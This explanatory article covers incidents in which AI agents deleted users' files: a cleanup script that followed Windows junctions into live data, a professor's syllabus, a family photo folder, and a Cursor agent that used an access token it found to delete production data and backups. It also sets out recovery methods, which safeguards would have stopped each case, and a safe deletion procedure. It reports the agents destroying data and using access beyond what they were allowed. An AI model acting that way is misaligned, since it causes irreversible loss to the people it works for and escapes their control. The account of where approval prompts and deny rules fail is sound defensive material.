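The articles by Antipov, InternetUA and SC Media UK mention no response from Anthropic and no later statement from the developer. They all appeared within about a week of the post, so they could have missed a later reply. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, returned to the case on 16 November and also reported no response. By then, no one had independently verified the account.

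### Undelete programs and shadow copies

Some Reddit users suggested undelete programs or Windows shadow copies, according to InternetUA. None of the articles reports that the developer tried either.

Whether an undelete program could recover the files depends on the type of drive, which the articles don't give. On a solid-state drive, TRIM would probably have left little to recover. If the drive was a hard disk, the developer's first step should be to stop using it. Rebuilding the mirror then could have destroyed recoverable data by writing thousands of new files, so it was still right to stop, as the agent's message asked.

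A shadow copy is a snapshot of a whole volume at one moment. Instead of copying the whole volume, Windows saves the old contents of each disk block just before a program changes it. Windows can then combine the saved blocks with the unchanged ones, which lets the user open the volume as it was at the time of the snapshot. If Windows had taken a snapshot on Monday morning and the script had run on Tuesday, the developer could have recovered Monday morning's files, but not any work done since.

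Such a snapshot would have been much more useful than an undelete program. It would have kept the files' original names and folders, including `.git/objects`, so restoring it would have recovered the project's history too. But it must have been taken before the deletion. On an ordinary Windows computer, snapshots usually come from System Protection, the feature that creates restore points. This feature may be off, and it often covers only the system drive. Windows also discards old snapshots when it runs out of space for them. An administrator can list the available snapshots with `vssadmin list shadows`.

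Another possible source for recovering files is the transcript of each session, which Claude Code saves in the user's profile folder. It normally includes the text of files the agent read or wrote. After ten repair tasks, it could have contained a good part of the analysis programs, but it wouldn't have contained years of options prices unless the agent had read them all into the conversation.

### How William Baude recovered his files

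Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the entire current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered all the files through Dropbox, which keeps a folder on the user's computer synchronised with a copy on its servers.

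According to agency reports in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of notes and then gone to lunch. The deleted files included the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and lecture notes from 2023. Baude came back to a message from Claude admitting the deletion. Claude had found one incorrect reference, between pages 484 and 485, but hadn't made the corrections. It suggested restoring the files through Dropbox.

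Cross dates the deletion to 4 November, the day before Baude posted about it on X, and attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history. Baude hasn't disclosed which Claude model or program was involved, so the cause is unknown. Nothing suggests that junctions contributed.

Synchronisation alone wouldn't have saved the files, because deleting a file from a Dropbox folder also removes it from the user's other devices. But Dropbox keeps deleted files and earlier versions on its servers for a limited time, typically 30 days or more, and deleting the local copy doesn't erase them. The agent therefore couldn't reach Baude's file history, as it could the September project's Git history.

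A family photo collection survived in a similar way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes a report by the venture capitalist Nick Davidov, who had asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. The agent instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of photos. Davidov later reported that Apple's support staff had helped recover them through iCloud.

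The September developer could have recovered the same way if the live files had been in a synchronised folder and had finished uploading. But a large collection of prices might not have fitted in an ordinary account, and any changes since the last upload would still have been lost.

### Which safeguards would have worked

The table shows how common safeguards would have applied to the deletion as the developer described it. Some answers depend on details missing from the press accounts, such as the developer's permission settings and the folder where the session started.

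| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Would it have helped recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to leave the originals alone | No, the developer had given one | No |
| Approval prompt | Only if the developer had spotted the fault in the script | No |
| Rule that blocks certain command text | Probably not | No |
| Hook that searches the mirror for junctions | Yes | No |
| Claude Code's checkpoints | No | At most for files the agent had edited |
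| Git worktree instead of the mirror | Yes, if it had no links to live files | No |
| Built-in sandbox | Yes, if only the mirror was open to changes, but it wasn't available on Windows without WSL2 | No |
| Separate account that can only read the live files | Yes | No |
| Virtual machine with its own copy of the data | No, but only the copy would have been lost | Yes, the originals would have survived |
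| Read-only permissions under the same account | Probably, unless the script or agent changed them | No |
| Backup on another machine | No | Yes, up to the last backup |

#### Instructions, prompts and rules

The developer's instruction didn't help because it named a goal, and the script violated that goal even though none of its paths looked wrong. A more specific instruction might have worked, such as "the mirror contains junctions to live files, so remove the links before you delete anything". But a developer who knew enough to write that would have been less likely to need it, and the model could still have made a mistake in the code. Cross argues that withholding write access gives a stronger guarantee than relying on how an agent interprets an instruction.

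Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs a command that could change files. In this case the request could have been as short as this:

```
python clean_mirror.py
```

The command shows neither a list of files nor the word "delete". The developer could have read the script, perhaps when the agent first asked to save it, but would have had to notice that a link check was missing or in the wrong place. A prompt that gave the number of files the script would delete, and their actual locations, would have been far more useful. Claude Code also lets users approve a command with "don't ask again", which saves a rule for later. If the developer had saved a broad rule for Python commands, the script could have run without a prompt.

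Deny rules have the same weakness. They block commands whose text matches a pattern, such as anything that begins with `rm -rf` or `rmdir /s`. Rules like these would have stopped some earlier deletions by agents, but they don't match `python clean_mirror.py`. Blocking every Python command would have stopped this script, but it would also have prevented most of the agent's useful work on the project.

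A hook can do more, because it is a program that the user writes and Claude Code runs at a set point, such as just before a command. A hook that only compares the command with a list of dangerous words fails in the same way as a deny rule. But a hook can also search the script for functions that delete files, or search the mirror for junctions and block every command until they are removed. Checking for junctions would have stopped the September deletion whatever language the script used, but the developer would have had to think of junctions in advance, so the check is more useful now as protection against a repeat.

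#### Checkpoints and worktrees

Checkpoints let a user return files to an earlier state during a Claude Code session. When Anthropic introduced them in September 2025, they covered edits Claude made with its own editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. This excluded changes made by a script started from the shell, so rewinding the session wouldn't have restored the 48,218 live files. Checkpoints might still have preserved earlier versions of the few files the agent had edited directly during the first ten tasks.

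A Git worktree could have replaced the mirror. Git creates a worktree as a new folder with real copies of the tracked files, so recursively deleting it removes only the copies. Git doesn't put untracked files in a new worktree, but according to Anthropic, users can list ignored files in `.worktreeinclude` and Claude Code will copy them in. Copying is safe but takes up disk space. If the developer had saved that space by adding junctions to the original price folders, a faulty cleanup script could have emptied those folders, just as one did in September.

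When a session works in a worktree, Claude Code also blocks direct edits to files in the main project folder, commands that run from that folder, and commands that redirect Git to it. For PowerShell commands, it checks only the starting folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, none of these checks tracks which files a shell command writes. A cleanup script started inside the worktree could therefore pass them all and still delete live files through a junction.

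Nor is a worktree a backup, since it shares the main project's Git object database.

#### Limits that the operating system enforces

A sandbox avoids the problem of judging a command by its text because the operating system checks each change as it happens. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files in the folder where the session started and blocks most changes elsewhere. If the session had started in the mirror, attempts to delete files behind a junction should have failed because those files were outside the mirror. If it had started in the live project, or in a folder containing both, the sandbox would have allowed the deletion.

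On 26 September 2026 Antipov reported that the built-in sandbox didn't support Windows without WSL2, so a developer on Windows had to move the work into WSL2 to use it. Any change in later versions of Claude Code should appear in its current documentation. The program also has a setting named `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, but Anthropic's worktree documentation doesn't explain whether it stops deletions made by a script. The setting couldn't protect live files that were in a working folder.

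Running the agent under a separate Windows account would have been more dependable if that account could read the live files but not change them. The script would then have deleted the mirror's own files and received "access denied" for the rest. The developer would first have had to remove a default permission that lets any signed-in user change files in a folder created at the top of the C: drive, such as `C:\project`.

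Read-only permissions under the developer's own account are weaker. A file's owner can normally change its permissions, and so can a program running under the owner's account, so an agent that met an "access denied" error might have tried to get around it. The read-only box in a file's properties protects even less, since many cleanup scripts clear it automatically. The permissions also have to cover folders, because Windows lets a program delete a file if it has permission to delete the contents of the folder that contains it. While the permissions are in place, the developer can't save changes to the live files either.

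In a virtual machine with its own copy of the project, a junction can lead only to folders inside that machine. If the script had run there, it could have deleted files in the copy but not the originals. This protection fails if the virtual machine can write to the host's drives, as the Mythic Society's loss showed. WSL2 allows such writes by default.

#### Backups

A current backup on another machine would have reduced a major loss to an interruption, though it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Antipov recommends keeping a separate backup and checking deletion commands before they run. The backup has to include the data that Git ignores, and it has to keep old versions, because a backup program that copies only the current state of the folder could copy the deletion as well.

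The agent must not be able to delete the backup either. Cross mentions a Cursor agent running Claude that reportedly deleted both the production data and the backups of PocketOS. The agent had found an access token for the company's infrastructure while troubleshooting a test environment. Keeping the backups off the developer's computer didn't help, because the token gave the agent access to them.

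### A safe way to delete a folder that contains junctions

The Python script below inspects a folder without deleting anything. It needs Python 3.12 or later.

```python
import os
from pathlib import Path

root = Path(r"C:\mirror")
if root.is_symlink() or root.is_junction():
    raise SystemExit("The starting folder is itself a link")

real_root = root.resolve()
links = []
count = 0

for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk(root):
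    if not Path(folder).resolve().is_relative_to(real_root):
        raise SystemExit(f"Outside the mirror: {folder}")
    for name in list(subfolders):
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if os.path.islink(path) or os.path.isjunction(path):
            links.append(path)
            subfolders.remove(name)
    count += len(files)

for path in links:
    print(path, "->", os.path.realpath(path))
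print(len(links), "links,", count, "files")
```

The script skips every link, resolves the real location of each folder it enters, and stops if that location is outside the mirror. For the small mirror in the account of the September deletion, it prints the junctions `prices` and `results` with their targets, then "2 links, 3 files".

The rest of the procedure uses this script as a dry run:

1. Close other programs that use the folder, and make sure a backup of the live files exists somewhere else.
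2. Run the script and read the list of links. Their targets are the folders that a careless delete would empty.
3. Remove each link with `rmdir` in the command prompt, for example `rmdir C:\mirror\prices`. Leave out `/s`. Without it, `rmdir` refuses to remove an ordinary folder that still has files in it, so a wrong path does little harm.
4. Run the script again. It should find no links and the same number of files as before.
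5. Compare that number with one from another source, such as the log of the program that built the mirror, and stop if the two differ.
6. Delete the folder with a tool that handles junctions correctly, such as `shutil.rmtree`, in case another program has added a link since the last check.

An agent can carry out the first five steps, show the user the list of links and the count, and wait for approval before the sixth. If disk space allows, renaming the old mirror and building the new one beside it is safer still. Renaming a folder doesn't affect anything its junctions point to, and the user can delete the old copy once the new one works.
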